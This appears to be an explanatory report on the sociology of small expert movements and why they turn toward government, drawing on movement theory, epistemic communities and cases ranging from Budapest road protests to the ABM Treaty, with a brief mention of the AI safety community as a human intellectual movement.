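# Why Small Expert Movements Turn Toward Policy and the State

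## What is an insular expert movement, and what counts as a turn to the state?

An insular expert movement is an organised effort for change whose members, arguments and money come mostly from a single educated or specialist circle. The members are scientists, doctors, economists or engineers who argue mainly with one another and are paid by universities, employers or a handful of donors. These movements can stay within their circle for years, and some later begin to ask for laws, public offices or new government programmes. A movement has made a turn to the state when it shifts its demands, staff or money toward changing what governments do, and the shift lasts.

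This subject has no standard theory of its own. Sociologists have written a lot about social movements and less about movements inside science, and political scientists have studied how experts advise governments, but each literature covers only part of the subject. *The Organization of Expert Activism* (Frickel, Torcasso and Anderson, 2015) observes that expert activists are so inconspicuous within social movements that researchers struggle to identify and study them systematically. It proposes a theory of "shadow mobilization" in response, but that theory deals with experts who work inside wider movements, which is a related but different problem.

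### Movements, intellectual movements and epistemic communities

Sociologists do not agree on what a social movement is. *Social Movements*, an encyclopedia entry (Giugni and Grasso, 2020), compares the main definitions. Charles Tilly, one of the founders of the field, defined a movement as a sustained challenge to powerholders, in the name of a population living under their rule, through repeated public displays of numbers, commitment, unity and worthiness. Sidney Tarrow's definition also includes a collective challenge and long interaction with elites, opponents and authorities, but leaves out the public displays. Mario Diani moved further from public protest, defining a movement as a network of informal interactions among people, groups or organisations who share a collective identity and are engaged in a political or cultural conflict.

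A few hundred toxicologists cannot make much of a show of numbers, so they would hardly count as a movement by Tilly's standard. By Diani's, they count once they have a common identity and someone to argue against, since the conflict may be cultural. Diani's definition is therefore more useful for small expert groups. It also helps avoid the common mistake of treating one institute or society as the whole movement, because it defines a movement as a network to which organisations belong.

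Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, applied these ideas to science and intellectual life. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme or intellectual project against resistance from other scientists or intellectuals. Muehlhauser's (2014) interview with Frickel, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, sets out the theory's defining features. Participants share a more or less coherent programme for changing what a field knows or how it works. Their practices violate the field's expectations and so meet resistance, without which the work would be ordinary research. They act together in an organised way, and the movement lasts for a limited time. Some movements promote a neglected topic, some promote a new theory or method, and others try to redraw the borders between disciplines.

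Frickel and Gross also call these movements "inherently political", meaning political within their field. Power, attention and other scarce resources are unequally distributed there, and a movement that succeeds takes some of them from others. An intellectual movement can be political in this sense, and succeed completely, without ever speaking to a government.

The theory proper consists of four propositions:

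1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints against the main tendencies of the day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when structural conditions give it access to key resources, such as jobs, research funding, prestige, and rare equipment or data.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits.
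4. Its success depends on how well participants frame their ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field.

The first proposition is based on the reasoning that dissent is risky and high-status people are best able to bear the risk. *R5* (2023), a set of informal reading notes on the article, gives the example of Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to Talcott Parsons, then a dominant figure in American sociology, led to the school of ethnomethodology. The places in the third proposition are laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments, especially those that train graduate students.

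Frickel and Gross drew the propositions from a varied set of cases, including failures. Muehlhauser presents them as a starting point because they were not based on a comprehensive survey of such movements. Frickel reported that by 2014 other scholars had mostly added elements to the theory and had not challenged its basic argument. He acknowledged that case studies, the field's usual method, do not yield general knowledge, and he wanted explicit comparisons across disciplines and countries. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a commentary on the article, objects to the term "general theory". It describes the propositions as generalisations about helpful conditions, with little on how particular institutions, networks and funding sources worked in particular cases. The objection seems fair, but the propositions can still be used as a checklist.

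The most important gap for this report is that Frickel and Gross set out to explain how a movement emerges, gains prestige and reaches some institutional stability within the world of ideas, not why it might later move into government. Judging by the reading notes in *R5*, they come closest to that question when they contrast intellectual movements with social movements. Intellectual movements are smaller and seek changes that most people would never notice. Their members risk their professional reputations, while members of some social movements risk prison or death. The notes also record an expectation that intellectual movements with ties to social movements will tend to have older leaders, whose careers can survive the risks of becoming political.

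Political scientists came at experts from the other end. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members have four things in common:

- values that give them a reason to act;
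- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
- standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they direct their professional skill in the belief that human welfare will benefit.

The members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists. In Haas's scheme, economists as a whole are a profession, because they share methods but not a set of values, whereas Keynesian economists might be an epistemic community.

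Haas distinguished epistemic communities from social movements and interest groups mainly by their knowledge. Members of an epistemic community share both values and an agreed body of knowledge, whereas members of a movement may want the same thing but disagree about causes or rely on disputed knowledge. He added a behavioural test. If anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, the experts would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. But experts whose reputations rest on those beliefs may not withdraw, and an observer could seldom check in advance whether they would. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the concept had not evolved much beyond the original volume and that most studies had looked narrowly at groups of scientists.

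An epistemic community also differs from an intellectual movement in being defined by recognition rather than by resistance within its field. Specialists who are still fighting their colleagues have a weak claim to speak for the field before a minister. But the same people can be rebels in one decade and recognised authorities in the next, so the two terms may describe different stages of one career.

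### Three measures of insularity

Groups can be insular to different degrees and in different ways. There is no standard scale, but three measures cover most of what people mean by "insular."

The first is who can join. Some circles require a doctorate, a publication record or an invitation, and others admit anyone who will learn the vocabulary. Haas saw professional pedigrees and tests of validity as a barrier that keeps outsiders from joining the community and limits their influence on the policy debate.

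The second measure is where the movement's members argue. A dispute in a specialist journal has a different audience from one in a newspaper or at a parliamentary hearing. A better check than public access is whether an informed outsider could reply and expect an answer, since a debate may be public and still unintelligible.

The third is who funds the movement. The money may come from members' employers, many small contributors, governments, or foundations and rich donors, an arrangement that scholars of social movements call patronage. A movement with one large patron is closed in this respect, no matter how many people take part.

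The scientists who advised on whaling show that an expert group can be closed in who may join and still fairly open in where it argues. In the study by M. J. Peterson that Haas introduces, the experts were cetologists, scientists who study whales. Peterson distinguishes them from the managers of the whaling industry and from the environmentalists who lobbied on the issue. Membership was closed because becoming a cetologist required scientific training. But the cetologists also argued well outside their discipline. Haas lists whaling among the cases in which experts helped frame the issue for collective debate and identified specific policies for governments to adopt. We can't infer from either their membership or their audience who paid for the work.

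A turn to the state therefore need not make a movement less insular overall. Its specialists can take their arguments into a ministry while its members and donors stay the same.

### Why the turn needs an explanation

Much of the older theory took for granted that people who want change will go to the government. Political process theory, which Giugni and Grasso describe as dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, explained the rise of movements by political opportunities, the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for challengers to be heard. Scholars most often examined the openness of political institutions, the stability of elite alignments, the presence of elite allies, and the state's capacity and inclination to repress. Researchers treated the state as the natural target, so they asked when a movement had a chance against it and had little reason to ask why the movement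 had chosen it.

Elizabeth Armstrong and Mary Bernstein argued in *Culture, Power, and Institutions* (2008) that power does not lie in the state alone. In their multi-institutional account, professions, firms, churches, medicine and schools also distribute resources and decide which categories and standards count, and a movement may challenge any of them. Researchers therefore need to explain why a movement targets the state rather than another institution.

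*Culture and Movements* (2016) credits the older school of political process scholars with accepting that some of the most lasting effects of movements were in everyday life. But it criticizes them for treating culture as separate from politics and as a constraint on strategy, when culture also shapes what people think their interests are and what they consider strategic.

The multi-institutional account fits expert movements better. At first, specialists usually want things that other specialists control, such as a place in the journals, a change in professional standards, or posts for their students. Even a dispute with a company doesn't have to go through a legislature. Giugni and Grasso list several ways in which movements affect the economy, including challenging corporations directly, setting up private systems of regulation across borders, and creating alternatives in the market. The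 older view is still partly right, because governments fund universities, license professions and regulate firms. A group that sets out to change a profession may therefore run into the state sooner than it expected.

Frickel and Gross treat the intellectual field as the arena in which movements act. Haas includes a policy enterprise in his definition of an epistemic community, so its members are oriented toward governments from the start. Neither theory was built to explain a movement's shift from the first situation to the second.

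### Signs of a turn, and changes that only look like one

A turn to the state is easiest to spot in a movement's demands. Experts who used their papers to ask colleagues to change their methods begin using them to ask a legislature for a statute or an agency for a rule. But demands are easy to make, and a single open letter is poor evidence of a lasting shift. Hiring is stronger evidence because it costs more, as when an institute that once employed only researchers takes on lawyers, lobbyists and former officials. A rising share of grant money for policy work shows the same shift among donors. Campaigning for a new public funding programme also counts as a turn to the state, but an ordinary application for a public research grant does not.

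Countries that require disclosure have records of lobbying, but these are incomplete because much advice is unpaid or informal. A charity that faces legal limits on lobbying may also leave it to a sister organisation, so counting the lobbying of all the related organisations together is safer than looking at any one of them.

Taking posts in government, from seats on advisory committees to permanent jobs, is another sign. Haas thought posts especially important because a community that consolidates bureaucratic power inside national administrations and international secretariats stands to institutionalise its influence. Posts are also the easiest sign to misread. In Haas's account, officials seek out experts when they face uncertainty, but some officials only want support for a policy they have already chosen, or someone to share the blame. A scientist who accepts such an invitation has entered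 government, but her movement may not have turned to the state. Why a movement seeks a role in government is a separate question from when officials invite experts in. The evidence of a real turn is strongest when several signs appear together and outlast the event that set them off.

A turn is a change of target, meaning the body that a movement wants to change. It is easily confused with a change of tactics. Inside tactics work through advice, contacts and positions, while outside tactics bring public pressure through protest, campaigns or votes. Both can be used on a company or on the state. If engineers who have been advising a company's board in private start to picket its headquarters, they have changed only their tactics. If they give up on the board and privately advise a regulator instead, they have turned to the state, even though their tactics are the same. This second move may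 draw less public attention than the first, which is a reason not to measure turns by counting demonstrations. The line between insiders and outsiders has also become less clear. Giugni and Grasso suggest that scholars look at situations instead of sorting organisations into fixed types, since the same body may lobby like an interest group on one occasion and protest like a movement on another.

### The AI safety community

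The AI safety community consists of overlapping networks of researchers, donors and advocates concerned with severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its parts differ in how closed they are and how much they deal with governments. It resembles an intellectual movement in Frickel and Gross's sense, because it has tried to direct a technical field toward problems that many in the field once neglected or dismissed. It fits Haas's definition less well, since its members disagree about how likely the harm is and what would prevent it. Some members took an early interest in the sociology of their own position. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, published Muehlhauser's interview with Frickel on its website. Muehlhauser asked who outside sociology might use such research. Frickel replied that the most obvious users were academic experts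 who wanted to change the direction of research in their field, but his main example was the American political dispute over climate change, in which scientists with good data and a sound theory had met opponents who organised first.

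## Why would experts without a mass following seek state power?

Scholars have proposed at least five distinct motives for experts to seek the state's support. The experts may need powerful allies because they have no mass following. They may have learned that persuasion can't compel people who refuse. They may want the law to recognise their profession's authority. Their donors may prefer to pay for advocacy. Finally, experts in general may gain when government grows. Much of the evidence comes from research on poor tenants, civil rights organisations and charities in formerly communist countries, so it doesn't apply directly to specialists.

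### Groups without numbers work through other people

A group that can't deliver votes or draw large crowds has little to offer the officials it wants to influence. Drawing on his studies of protest organisations in four American cities and Mississippi, Lipsky (1968), in *Protest as a Political Resource*, explained how such a group might still bargain. In his model, group A wants something from B but has nothing that B wants. So A stages a protest, journalists report it, and the news reaches people whose opinion matters to B. If those people sympathise, B may respond to them in a way that also helps A.

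Protest that relies on third parties is fragile, because its leaders have to satisfy their own members, the media, the third parties and the target all at once. Angry speeches may hold the members and earn press coverage, but officials may then refuse to meet with the speakers. The target can also satisfy the third parties without giving the protesters much. Lipsky lists ways city agencies did this, including ceremonies, quick repairs in the worst cases, and studies that took longer than the protesters could sustain their campaign. He concluded that relatively powerless groups usually could not depend on third parties in the long run and needed stable resources of their own.

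Experts start from a better position than the tenants Lipsky studied. He set aside high-status groups because status is already something to bargain with. Experts also have resources such as trained staff and data that officials trust, which he found protest groups lacked when they tried to enter policy discussions. It makes sense for experts to skip protest and go straight to people in power who already share some of their aims. But this argument isn't specific to government. Lipsky wrote about city agencies for clarity and assumed that his points held for other targets, so a group without a mass following could just as well look for allies on a company's board.

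Petrova and Tarrow (2007), in *Transactional and Participatory Activism in the Emerging European Polity*, studied the formerly communist countries of East-Central Europe, where most civic groups lacked a mass following. They cite figures from the political scientist Marc Howard showing that the average citizen of a post-communist country belonged to 0.91 organisations, compared with 1.82 in countries that had left other kinds of authoritarian rule and 2.39 in older democracies. Many scholars had concluded that civil society in the region was weak.

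Petrova and Tarrow accepted the figures but thought they measured only one side of activism. They distinguished participatory activism, the extent to which people join, vote and take part in civic life, from transactional activism, the ties that organised groups form with one another and with parties, officials and other institutions. The two can vary independently, so a country may have few marchers and many well-connected groups.

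The main example is a fight over the M0, a ring road around Budapest. The original plan took its northern section within 250 metres of a housing estate with 5,000 residents and within 150 metres of a nursery school. Residents formed an association and asked for help from the Clean Air Action Group, a national federation of environmental organisations. The federation argued in a report that exhaust and noise would exceed Hungarian standards by 25 to 30 per cent. It then organised a demonstration with the residents and joined them in suing the state. In July 1999 a Budapest court ordered construction to stop, but the builders finished the section anyway.

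The campaigners also asked the European Investment Bank to withdraw its money, and when the bank refused, they went to the EU Ombudsman. He found no maladministration but held that the bank must check whether the projects it finances have had a proper environmental assessment. Within a few years, a neighbourhood group with no evident mass support had reached EU institutions, but it still lost its fight over the road. Petrova and Tarrow acknowledge that the case may not be typical.

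Petrova and Tarrow's wider data are mixed. On an American government index of advocacy capacity, where 1 is best and 7 is worst, Poland and the Baltic states scored about 2 in 2004. Hungary, where the ring-road campaign took place, had slipped from 1.0 in 1998 to 3.3. Petrova and Tarrow warn that these scores, which rest largely on the judgement of donors' experts, may be too optimistic.

A United Nations survey of Bulgarian local governments found that, after drafting their development plans, 56 per cent of municipalities consulted non-governmental organisations and only 25 per cent consulted local citizens, as the theory would lead one to expect. But among municipalities that had drawn up their plans with citizens, directly or through civic organisations, 75 per cent carried out at least half of what they had promised, compared with 50 per cent of those that relied on outside consultants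 or national officials. This makes it harder to extend the theory to experts, since consultants are experts and an insular movement lacks citizen involvement. However, well-run municipalities may have been more likely to consult widely in the first place.

Mazák and Diviák (2017), in *Transactional activism without transactions*, objected that nobody had shown how ties among groups produce influence. They studied a case where ties should have mattered a great deal, Reconstruction of the State, a joint campaign by Czech anti-corruption groups for nine laws. Before the parliamentary election of October 2013, more than 1,500 of almost 6,000 candidates signed its pledge, and 157 of the 200 elected deputies had promised to support at least six of the laws. Parliament passed five anti-corruption bills between 2013 and 2017, and Mazák and Němcová (2023), in *Manoeuvring towards Success*, describe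 the campaign as heavily involved.

Mazák and Diviák sent a questionnaire to the 19 member organisations and received 18 replies. About half of all possible pairs had cooperated, which looked impressive by the loose standard of earlier research. But when they asked which organisations had mattered most for particular jobs, they found that one member, Frank Bold, dominated coordination, publicity and fundraising. It also led the legal work, with substantial help from two others. Only Transparency International matched it, and only in getting access to politicians. Just three organisations counted the campaign among their most important activities.

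If the members did not share the work, something else must explain the success. Mazák and Diviák suggest that recent elections had filled Parliament with newcomers who felt insecure in their seats. They also point to regional volunteers who repeatedly emailed and phoned candidates. One backer, who estimated that there were about 400 volunteers, thought they were the most important part of the campaign. They were hardly a mass following, but they applied the pressure that transactional activism is supposed to do without.

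The Czech study undermines only part of the concept. Mazák and Diviák did not measure ties between the groups and politicians, and they accept that a show of unity by nearly 20 organisations may have attracted journalists and volunteers. Specialists usually care more about reaching officials than about dividing work among charities, so ties to politicians matter more to them, but there is little evidence about those ties.

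### Persuasion does not bind those who refuse

American protests against segregated housing usually targeted the government and rarely individual homeowners. Lipsky explains this with political scientist James Q. Wilson's idea that protest works better against a unified target than a dispersed one. A law could also compel homeowners who refused to cooperate, which a campaigner could not do even after talking to every one of them.

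The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group may fail to act on an interest they all share unless someone coerces them or rewards each of them separately. An expert who wants a whole industry to be more careful may run into this problem even if every firm agrees with her.

In an invented example, four developers of a risky technology each choose between racing and going slow to leave time for safety work. The payoffs below combine a developer's profits with its share of the harm that racing does to everyone. The last column shows what happens if someone imposes a penalty of 5 on any developer that races.

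| Other developers racing | Payoff for going slow | Payoff for racing | Payoff for racing with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | −1 |

Without a penalty, racing yields more in every row, so all four race and get 4 each, although they would get 10 each if they all went slow.

Suppose that experts persuade three of the four developers to slow down. The fourth gets 14 by racing and would get only 10 by joining the others. The experts' success has increased what this developer loses by slowing down, from 2 when somebody else is racing to 4 when nobody else is. The three who agreed now get 6 each, up from 4, but any of them could get 8 by racing again. If one does, the two still going slow get 4 each, and either could get 6 by racing. If a second does, the last gets 2 and could get 4. Unless the three have come to value caution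 for its own sake, they return to racing one by one until everyone is racing.

A penalty changes this only if it exceeds 4, the most that any developer can gain by racing. With a penalty of 3, a developer racing alone would still get 11 instead of 10, while the other three would do better to stay slow. The result would be one racer and three cautious developers, as it was after the experts' partial success. With any penalty above 4, going slow is best for each developer whatever the others do, so all four get 10 and nobody is penalized. This assumes that racers always get caught. If an inspector catches only half of them, the penalty must exceed 8 to deter a developer that goes by the average result.

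The example also shows why firms might welcome a rule that restrains them. Each developer prefers that the penalty apply to all four, since it then gets 10 instead of 4, but none wants to be the only one under the rule.

None of this proves that the enforcer must be a state. An insurer could refuse to cover developers that race, or the only supplier of an essential part could refuse to sell to them. The multi-institutional account of movements allows for such targets. *The Targets of Social Movements* (2004) uses data on 4,654 protest events to examine whom movements target.

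The developers might police themselves if they face the same choice repeatedly, can see what the others did, and agree to race permanently once anyone does. A developer that breaks the agreement gets 14 once and 4 in every later round, while one that keeps it gets 10 each round. A developer does better by keeping the agreement as long as it values each round at least 40 per cent as much as the one before. Olson thought that small groups could often manage without coercion, so the case for a state is stronger with thousands of firms than with four. It is also stronger if winning the race once ends the game, because there are then no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

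The effect of a penalty also depends on how many developers the state can reach. If one of the four is abroad and beyond the penalty, it races and gets 14, while the three at home get 6 each. With two abroad, the two at home get 4 each, the same as when everyone was racing. With three abroad, the only developer under the rule gets 2 and would have done better with no rule. A national law can therefore help the firms that obey it, make no difference to them, or harm them.

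Real governments are also less reliable than the invented penalty. In Budapest, a court order did not stop the road. Legislators' promises can also fail. At least 148 of the 200 Czech deputies signed pledges to support each of the nine laws, easily enough to pass them, but Mazák and Diviák report that more than three and a half years later Parliament had passed only five.

### Professions want the law to recognise their authority

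Some experts want the law not only to bind other people but also to establish who is competent to do a certain kind of work. The sociologist Andrew Abbott gave the best-known account of this in *The System of Professions* (1988). His central idea is jurisdiction, the link between a profession and the work it controls. Professions diagnose problems, reason about them and treat them, and their abstract knowledge allows them to claim new problems. Several professions may want the same work, so when one gains jurisdiction, another often loses it.

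In Abbott's account, professions press their claims in the workplace, before the public and in the legal system. Law can give a profession benefits such as a monopoly over certain tasks, a right to payment from public funds or insurers, and control over titles, which respect alone cannot. A profession that fears competition from neighbouring professions therefore has a reason to go to the legislature even if it has no objection to any government policy.

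One of Abbott's main cases is the American treatment of personal problems such as unhappiness and anxiety. The clergy had long dealt with these problems but did not develop their own body of abstract knowledge about them. Neurologists and then psychiatrists did, and took over much of the work. Psychiatrists later had to defend it against psychologists and social workers. The case supports the view that experts fight over who may treat a problem as well as how to treat it. It is less direct evidence that experts seek state power, because the contest was largely about ideas and public acceptance, and legal recognition often confirms a position a profession has already won elsewhere. In the workplace, people from different professions may also do one another's jobs regardless of the law.

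The account also fits some experts much better than others. Doctors and engineers have clients and tasks that a law can reserve for them. A movement inside science that wants better statistical methods has little use for a licence, because it mainly needs to convince editors and colleagues. Even when an expert movement wants legislation, the demand may have nothing to do with jurisdiction. Toxicologists would gain no jurisdiction from a ban on a chemical, but they would gain some from a rule that every new chemical must pass a test by a qualified toxicologist. Abbott's theory gives a reason to expect the second demand, but that demand is not proof of a selfish motive, because both could come from sincere concern about poisoning.

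### Patrons prefer professional advocacy

Lawyers, office rent and years of policy research cost money, and insular movements seldom have enough members to pay for them. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, who helped found resource mobilisation theory, argued in 1973 that American movements were becoming more professional as outside money grew. They described a new kind of organisation that tried to influence policy on behalf of a group it claimed to speak for. It had full-time leaders, few or no real members, and funds that came largely from people outside that group. Their 1977 article, reprinted in the collection *Social Movements Theory and Post Socialist Movements*, treats dependence on external support, and the tactics that authorities use to control or absorb movements, as central subjects for research.

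Whether patronage leads a movement toward the state depends on what patrons prefer to fund. Foundations have to account for their grants, and an organisation with salaried staff and written plans is easier to assess than a crowd. Such staff are also well suited to the inside tactics that Minkoff (1995) calls institutional advocacy. An expert movement already resembles the organisation that McCarthy and Zald described, so a donor who wants policy work need not change it much.

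Patrons can change what an organisation works on. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading American civil rights organisation, moved from campaigning against racial violence to focusing on education because of its biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund. According to HistPhil's *Do Foundations Co-opt Civil Rights Organizations* (2015), a short account of the same case, the NAACP's black leaders made clear while negotiating a grant that they preferred to concentrate on violence. The fund insisted on education and labour, which matched its own mission, and the NAACP was short of cash.

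The NAACP case is strong evidence that money can redirect an organisation, but weak evidence that money turns one toward the state, because the NAACP had already been asking Congress for a federal law against lynching. Its focus then shifted from lynching to school segregation, which it challenged in the courts rather than in Congress.

East-Central Europe after 1989 fits the theory better. Foreign donors funded civic groups in countries where few people joined organisations, and Mazák and Diviák note that scholars usually credit this money with making the groups professional and independent of mass participation. Petrova and Tarrow cite research finding that advocacy and political work made up twice as large a share of non-profit activity there as in the West. Some scholars think the money tamed the groups and cut them off from ordinary people, while others think it made it possible for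 them to act at all.

The best-known test of McCarthy and Zald's argument, published by J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert in 1986, contradicted an important part of it. Jenkins had already questioned the argument in a review, *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements* (1983), where he argued that a group's own organisation did most to determine whether it could mobilise. The 1986 study covered the black civil rights movement from the 1950s to 1980. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university course slides, Jenkins and Eckert combined newspaper data on movement events with data on funding to examine whether professional organisations and outside money had started the movement, and whether elite money had later co-opted or channelled it.

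Mobilisation came before the external funding, so patrons could not have started the movement. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that patrons had channelled it toward professional organisations, which is a milder effect than buying off its leaders. The slides also present the finances of seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 as a sign that militancy by radicals increased funding for moderates.

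In a later study covering 1953 to 1990, Jenkins and Abigail Halcli also concluded that foundations mostly gave money in response to protest. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, an essay reposted to a mailing list, cites their study but also gives a counterexample. In 1953, before the movement's major protests, two foundations began paying for voter education at the Highlander Center, a training school for activists in the South.

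These findings may not carry over to specialists. Civil rights donors were reacting to protests, and researchers who don't protest give donors no such signal. A rich patron might therefore come first more easily in an expert movement than in a popular one. But patrons don't always favor working through the state. Many fund laboratories and fellowships, and American private foundations are not allowed to earmark grants for lobbying. Money better explains how a movement can afford to turn to the state than why it wants to.

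### Experts may gain as a class when the state grows

The most cynical explanation is that experts want a larger state because they will help to run it. In *The Future of Intellectuals and the Rise of the New Class* (1979), Alvin Gouldner argued that educated people were becoming a class with interests of their own. They owned cultural capital, the training and credentials that brought them income and influence. They also shared a way of arguing in which claims must rest on reasons, not on the speaker's rank. Gouldner thought this undermined old elites and gave an advantage to people who had learned to argue that way. By his reasoning, a government that does more planning, inspecting and evaluating makes the new class's cultural capital more valuable.

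György Konrád and Iván Szelényi made a more specific argument about the Soviet bloc in *The Intellectuals on the Road to Class Power*, which appeared in English in the same year. In a market economy, owners of capital decide how to use the surplus, and their ownership justifies the decision. In a planned economy, the state collects and redistributes the surplus, and planners have to justify their choices by claiming to know what society needs. Konrád and Szelényi concluded that because planners' authority rests on knowledge, intellectuals could become a ruling class under state socialism in a way they could not under capitalism.

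The planned economies are the best evidence for the argument, but they also show its limits. Szelényi later revised the argument, partly because the party bureaucracy had not shared its power with intellectuals as the two men had expected. Intellectuals were also among the regimes' best-known opponents. After 1989, Petrova and Tarrow report, former opposition activists moved en masse into government and business. Since business attracted them as well, they may have wanted good positions generally rather than state power in particular.

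A more basic reply is that advocacy can damage the standing that makes an expert useful. Lipsky observed that few people can be convincing as advocate and arbiter at the same time, and that officials discount data from groups known mainly for dramatising issues. Frickel and Gross likewise associated political ties with professional risks. A scientist who testifies for a bill may lose the trust of colleagues who dislike it and of officials who wanted a neutral adviser.

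A theory of class interest also has trouble explaining why any one expert would campaign for a new agency. If the agency benefits thousands of experts, most of them will benefit whether or not they campaigned for it, while the scientist who campaigned damages her own reputation. Each expert would do best to let somebody else speak up, much as each developer in the invented example did best to let the others go slow. A shared interest in a larger state may make experts receptive to the idea, but explaining why one of them acts on it requires a more personal motive, such as conviction, a job or a grant.

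### How to tell the motives apart

A movement can have several of these motives at once, and any of them could produce a broad demand for regulation, so the details of the demand are more revealing. Experts who only want to bind a holdout should be content with a simple penalty that a court can apply, while those who want work or power should prefer a rule that needs specialists to interpret it. Timing is also evidence of motive, because turning to the state after a broken agreement suggests a different cause from doing so after a large grant.

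| Motive | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of numbers | The movement relies on go-betweens against any target, firms included, and relies on them less as its own following grows. | A movement gains a large following and still depends just as much on a few well-placed allies. |
| Persuasion does not bind | The turn comes after a voluntary agreement fails or a competitor refuses to join, and firms that already comply support the rule. | The movement seeks a law although everyone concerned is complying, or rejects a private enforcer that works equally well. |
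| Legal recognition | The movement asks for licences, protected titles or reserved tasks, and its main opponents are neighbouring professions. | The movement asks for bans or taxes that give its members no special role. |
| Patronage | Policy work grows and shrinks with grants, even when the problem and the members' beliefs stay the same. | Members begin the policy work unpaid, or continue it after donors withdraw. |
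| Class power | Experts from many fields favour broad official discretion, including on questions outside their own specialities. | Experts prefer simple rules that need few officials, or stay out of politics when a larger state would benefit them. |

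## When do governments let small groups of experts in?

Experts can want influence over a government for years without getting any. Much depends on whether officials need advice or an ally. The best-known theory of when officials turn to experts, Haas's, starts from what officials don't know. Other scholars give more weight to timing and the structure of political institutions.

### Uncertainty and the demand for advice

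By the time Haas wrote, governments had taken on a great deal of technical work. He cites figures showing that 70 independent countries had about 850 ministries around 1950 (12 each), while 140 countries had 2,500 in 1975 (nearly 18 each). The American federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. Yet the studies of American science policy he reviewed found that scientists had only slight, short-lived influence. Governments could evidently hire experts without following their advice, so he needed to explain when officials would defer to them.

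His explanation has three steps, which he calls uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Uncertainty creates demand for experts. Officials may be unable to judge a policy because its success depends on what other countries do, or because they can estimate only some of its consequences. A minister deciding whether to ban a chemical that may damage the ozone layer faces both problems. She needs someone to explain how the chemical affects the atmosphere and what a ban would change, because raw measurements and guesses about other governments' intentions won't help her much.

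Uncertainty also disrupts ordinary politics. Leaders who don't understand a problem can't easily tell who their allies will be or which position will help them stay in power, and their usual procedures may stop working. But officials don't always notice how little they understand. Haas thought it often took a crisis to make them break from habit and seek help, although experts could sometimes cause the shock themselves by publishing an alarming finding.

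The experts then interpret the problem for officials, explaining what causes it, how it is connected to other problems and which policies might work. This may change what officials think their country's interests are. Politicians still make the final choice, but experts can narrow it beforehand by ruling out some options as unworkable.

In the last step, some of the experts take government posts and their view becomes routine. Officials who have adopted it may then persuade other governments. Haas argued that cooperation could continue in this way even after the balance of power that first supported it had changed.

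However, experts can lose influence even when their idea becomes routine. Cross describes a study by William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis of the experts who persuaded governments to include services, such as banking and transport, in world trade negotiations. At first, governments did not discuss services as a form of trade. The experts' influence declined once they had convinced governments.

The theory's weakest point is its account of whom officials listen to. Haas's volume drew on two schools of thought. One holds that officials will defer to anyone who offers credible technical advice, and the other that they will defer only to advice that serves aims they already have. If the second is right, uncertainty may explain when officials ask for help, but not whose help they accept, which depends on politics. Haas replied that leaders who are unsure where their interests lie can't simply pick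 the experts who serve those interests, and that experts invited for political reasons sometimes push policy further than the officials who invited them intended.

He also conceded that political considerations tend to settle the issue when the evidence is ambiguous and experts are divided, and that officials may even use experts' probability estimates to justify waiting until someone else has to deal with the problem. In one of the volume's cases, John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, British and American economists could agree only on matters far from the main political fights.

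The volume compares officials' beliefs over time, and compares countries where experts were active with countries where they were not, so it is more than a collection of success stories. But it covers only seven expert groups, too few to show how often experts try to gain access to government and fail.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The volume's best-known case is Emanuel Adler's study of American arms control experts. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles to two sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. The agreement was strange because each government was promising to leave most of its own population undefended.

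A circle of strategists, economists and physicists had worked out this reasoning by the early 1960s. Many of them were at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. If each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, neither gains by attacking first. A good missile defence could upset this balance, because its owner might think it could strike first and then block whatever the other side had left to fire back. The other side, fearing this, would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. Both countries could therefore be safer without missile defences.

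Each of Haas's steps appears in the case. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so officials had no experience to test their policies against and relied on theories and models. The experts defined the danger as instability, which made defences part of the problem. Then some of them went into government. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who had taken part in the early discussions, became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. The experts also took their argument to Soviet scientists at private conferences. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara presented it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin rejected the idea that defending one's country could be harmful, but his government signed the treaty five years later. Cross points out that this expert community changed international policy even though it was American rather than international.

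Governments may simply pick the experts who suit them. By 1969 American strategists were openly divided over missile defence. Donald Brennan and Albert Wohlstetter, both prominent in the earlier discussions, supported it, so President Nixon could find serious experts on either side. He chose to build a limited system, partly to have something to trade in negotiations. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop the programme. Suburban residents had protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near them, and critics doubted that the system would work.

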